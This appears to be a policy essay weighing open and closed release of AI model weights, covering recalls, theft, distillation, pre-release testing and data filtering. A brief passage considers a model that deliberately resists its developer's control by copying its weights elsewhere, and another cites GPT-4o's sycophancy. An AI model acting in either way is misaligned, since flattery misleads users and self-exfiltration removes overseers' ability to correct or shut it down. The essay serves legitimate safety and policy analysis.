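Zuckerberg's position has shifted several times. In 2024 he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Early in 2026, Meta declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*.

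That August, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of small open models distilled from Muse Spark, the same day. In October it published the much larger Muse Spark Open but kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

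Meta now withholds its best model and publishes less advanced ones. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that closing models off will not work, unless Meta thinks a few months' delay is worthwhile. Meta may also want to sell its best model. Platformer observes that the proposals in the August essay, which include legal protection for distillation, closely match Meta's commercial interests. Because those interests could also explain why Meta withholds its best model, its behaviour is weak evidence about the security of closed weights.

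### The argument for keeping control

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) is an early and careful defence of closed release. He points out that a model is both information and a tool. Someone who has the file can inspect it, alter it and pass it on, while a customer of an API can use the tool without having the information needed to rebuild it. He thinks developers cannot get the same control by publishing only part of the information, because users will know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, but anyone could make it work with substitute code from the internet.

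Keeping a model on its own servers lets a developer choose its customers, watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and withdraw an ability that turns out to be unsafe. Most of these controls work from the first day, so they are useful even when a recall would come too late. In the table's last row, open models are four months behind and catch up before the developer discovers the danger, so a recall achieves nothing. During those four months, the developer could still block harmful requests and ban the people who made them. These early controls are a better argument for closed release than the ability to recall a model, because they don't depend on anyone discovering the danger in time.

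Shevlane wrote that restrictions on use are not enough unless the developer also stops people from copying the model, a condition the usual argument leaves out. He named two kinds of copying, stealing the model's files and training new models on its outputs, and suggested limiting each user's requests to prevent the second. Resellers with thousands of accounts have since made such limits much less effective. By Shevlane's standard, a developer has only partial control over a model if rivals can collect millions of its answers through an API.

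He also discusses the objection that closed release gives developers too much power. He replies that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Governments or independent bodies, rather than companies, could set the rules for access. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that this can also go badly, because the customers who lost access had no say in the decision.

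### Using the time to prepare

A recall that gains a few months is of little use if nothing changes in that time. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist and former OpenAI board member, wrote in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should treat the gap between leading models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". By this she means a limited period in which to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

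In her view, restricting the most advanced models of the day is feasible because training them always takes enormous computing power. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder every year because the cost of reproducing it falls. She writes that a task that once took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it.

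Toner therefore opposes trying indefinitely to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but she supports modest delays. In her scheme, the buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a specific danger and ends when the ability is widely available. Better forecasts can make it start earlier, and restrictions on access, including recalls, can make it end later. The 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which treats resilience as a society's capacity to adapt, likewise calls adaptation a "crucial complement" to changing what models can do.

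Toner's proposal depends on how long the preparations take. If a country needs two years to secure its water and power companies, neither 1.8 months nor nine months is enough, so it has to start when the danger is foreseeable rather than when a developer withdraws a model. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

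### When the danger is hacking

Extra time is most useful against hacking, because defenders can remove the flaws that attackers would exploit. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and programmers can fix 200 a month. If a recall gives them 1.8 extra months, they can fix 360 flaws. With nine months, they can fix all 1,000, although some organisations will be slow to install the updates.

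But the programmers first have to find the flaws, and the withdrawn model may be the best tool for that. In June 2026, defenders using Mythos 5 lost access along with everyone else. Limiting access to defenders the developer has vetted would make better use of the time than a complete shutdown. Z.ai followed a similar plan with GLM-5.3. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, then other users got access through an API, and Z.ai published the weights last.

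The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reports that Zuckerberg thinks giving many people powerful models is a good way to deal with cyberattacks, as it has been with open-source software. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, he also wants to give the government early access to the most powerful models, along with engineers to find and fix security flaws, but without delaying public release. This only works if the company already leaves enough time between the end of training and release. If the engineers need three months and the company plans to launch in one, either the launch has to wait or the public gets the model before the fixes are ready.

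### When the danger is biological

Recall is less useful against biological weapons. Someone who obtained a workable method before the shutdown still has it, and no software update can make people immune to a virus. In Time's report on the 2024 letter, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI replied to Zuckerberg that a virus can kill within days, while getting a treatment to people can take years. By 2026 Zuckerberg treated biology differently from hacking, and said governments and other institutions should coordinate how companies deploy advanced models.

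A recall may still help while an attacker is at work. Written instructions are seldom enough in a laboratory, and someone whose experiment fails may want to ask the model what went wrong, since saved answers cannot address a new problem. Troubleshooting is one of the abilities that developers test for, but open models may already offer it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open models did about as well. If that test is a good guide, recalling the closed model would have gained almost no time. But the test may be a poor guide, because the best models were within five points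 of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, and a test on which most models score that well may hide differences that matter in a laboratory.

Preparations can make an attack harder or less deadly even when the information is available. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many related viruses. Screening rules might take months to introduce, but new vaccines would probably take years, so the time gained by a recall can help more with screening than with vaccines.

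### When the model itself misbehaves

A recall works best when the problem is behaviour that nobody wants, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rollback of that model with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

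The example favours closed release because no rival was trying to reproduce GPT-4o's flattery. L was therefore effectively unlimited, but it would be limited for a sought-after ability such as hacking.

Open release is also less of an obstacle to fixing a fault when the fault bothers users. If gpt-oss-120b had flattered people excessively, OpenAI could have published a better version, and most users would have had a reason to install it. Some would not have heard about it, and companies with products built on the old version might have been slow to switch.

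A model that deliberately resists its developer's control would be harder to recall. Shutting down the service might not be enough if the model had already copied its weights elsewhere. Toner says her argument does not cover this danger, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Testing a closed model before release

Tse and colleagues recommend a lower threshold of dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, partly because well-equipped specialists can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the modified model for people who could not have done it themselves. Open models should therefore undergo worst-case tests, in which the developer fine-tunes the model for harm and measures what it can then do. The framework allows developers to assess closed models as they intend to run them, with safeguards in place.

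That is the right way to find out what an ordinary customer can do, but it reveals little about what a thief could do, so a closed developer should also run the worst-case tests. It already has the weights it needs, and it may have tested an earlier version this way. To estimate what an imitator would gain, it could also train a smaller model on answers that its safeguards allow, then apply reinforcement learning.

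Open and closed models can be held to different results on the same tests. An open developer has to assume that somebody will use the model without safeguards. A closed developer can accept a worse result if theft is unlikely and rivals are far behind, but it should have to justify both assumptions. If rivals are four months behind and the developer usually takes five months to discover serious problems, being able to recall the model is no reason to test it less thoroughly.

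Tse and colleagues partly agree that testing matters less when an ability will soon be available anyway. They recommend lighter checks for open models well below the frontier and the most intensive ones for those that surpass the leading closed models. However, the first company to offer an ability also helps others reach it, by showing that it is possible and by supplying answers they can train on, so it should not assume that its rivals would have caught up just as quickly if it had waited. Tse and colleagues add that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looked acceptable at the time.

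More testing before release also increases the time a recall would gain. In the example with a four-month lag, finding the danger on the day of release instead of two months later doubles that time from 1.8 to 3.6 months. If the developer finds it earlier and never releases the model, rivals also have no answers to copy.

An open developer can get some of the advantages of closed release by offering its model through an API first. If it waits three months before publishing the weights and discovers a danger after two, it can cancel publication and withdraw the service. The recall then gains as much time as it would for a closed model. Tse and colleagues recommend such staged releases for models of intermediate risk. Their benefit depends on whether the developer looks for problems during the wait and is willing to cancel.

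### Security before and after training

Whether a closed model is safe to release depends partly on how well the developer can protect its weights. With a 12-month lag and discovery after two months, reducing the chance of theft from 50% to 10% adds four months to the time a recall buys. A theft can also weaken the safeguards on the service that remains. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone with the stolen weights could practise unobserved on the same model before attacking the developer's service.

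But postponing the release does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights exist before the public can use the model, and partly trained versions exist even earlier. If testing and preparations take two months after training ends and the risk of theft is 5% a month, the chance that somebody has stolen the weights by launch day is about 10%. Release can add to the risk, because the developer may copy the weights to more servers and to cloud companies. Still, the risk of theft begins mainly when the model becomes capable enough to be worth stealing, while the risk of distillation begins when outsiders can first send it requests.

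A developer should therefore test for dangerous abilities during training, so that it can move the weights to better-protected systems before they become a valuable target. If it cannot protect the weights well enough, it may have to pause training or destroy them, because holding back the product is not enough.

Company policies and laws reflect this only in part. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models in the top category, "Critical". In June 2026, Anthropic promised selected government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, for testing before broad release. Meta has given an independent board the power to approve its safety criteria for releases and to check compliance, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg*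 (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's commitments concern the release decision, so a dangerous model could remain on company servers for some time before outsiders examined it. The European Code of Practice calls for security throughout a model's life, and California's SB 53 also covers unreleased weights.

Some of the most durable protection has to begin before training, because a thief can remove a model's refusals more easily than add knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues report that developers can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons by filtering its training data, and that one filtering method took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. That method also discarded many harmless documents, and another group's attempt to filter data for gpt-oss had little effect. Tse and colleagues add that a user can still supply the missing information through a search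 tool. Filtering is harder to apply to hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of the leading methods. A developer that relies on filtering therefore has to choose what to leave out of the training data before it knows how capable the model will be and before it decides whether to publish the weights.
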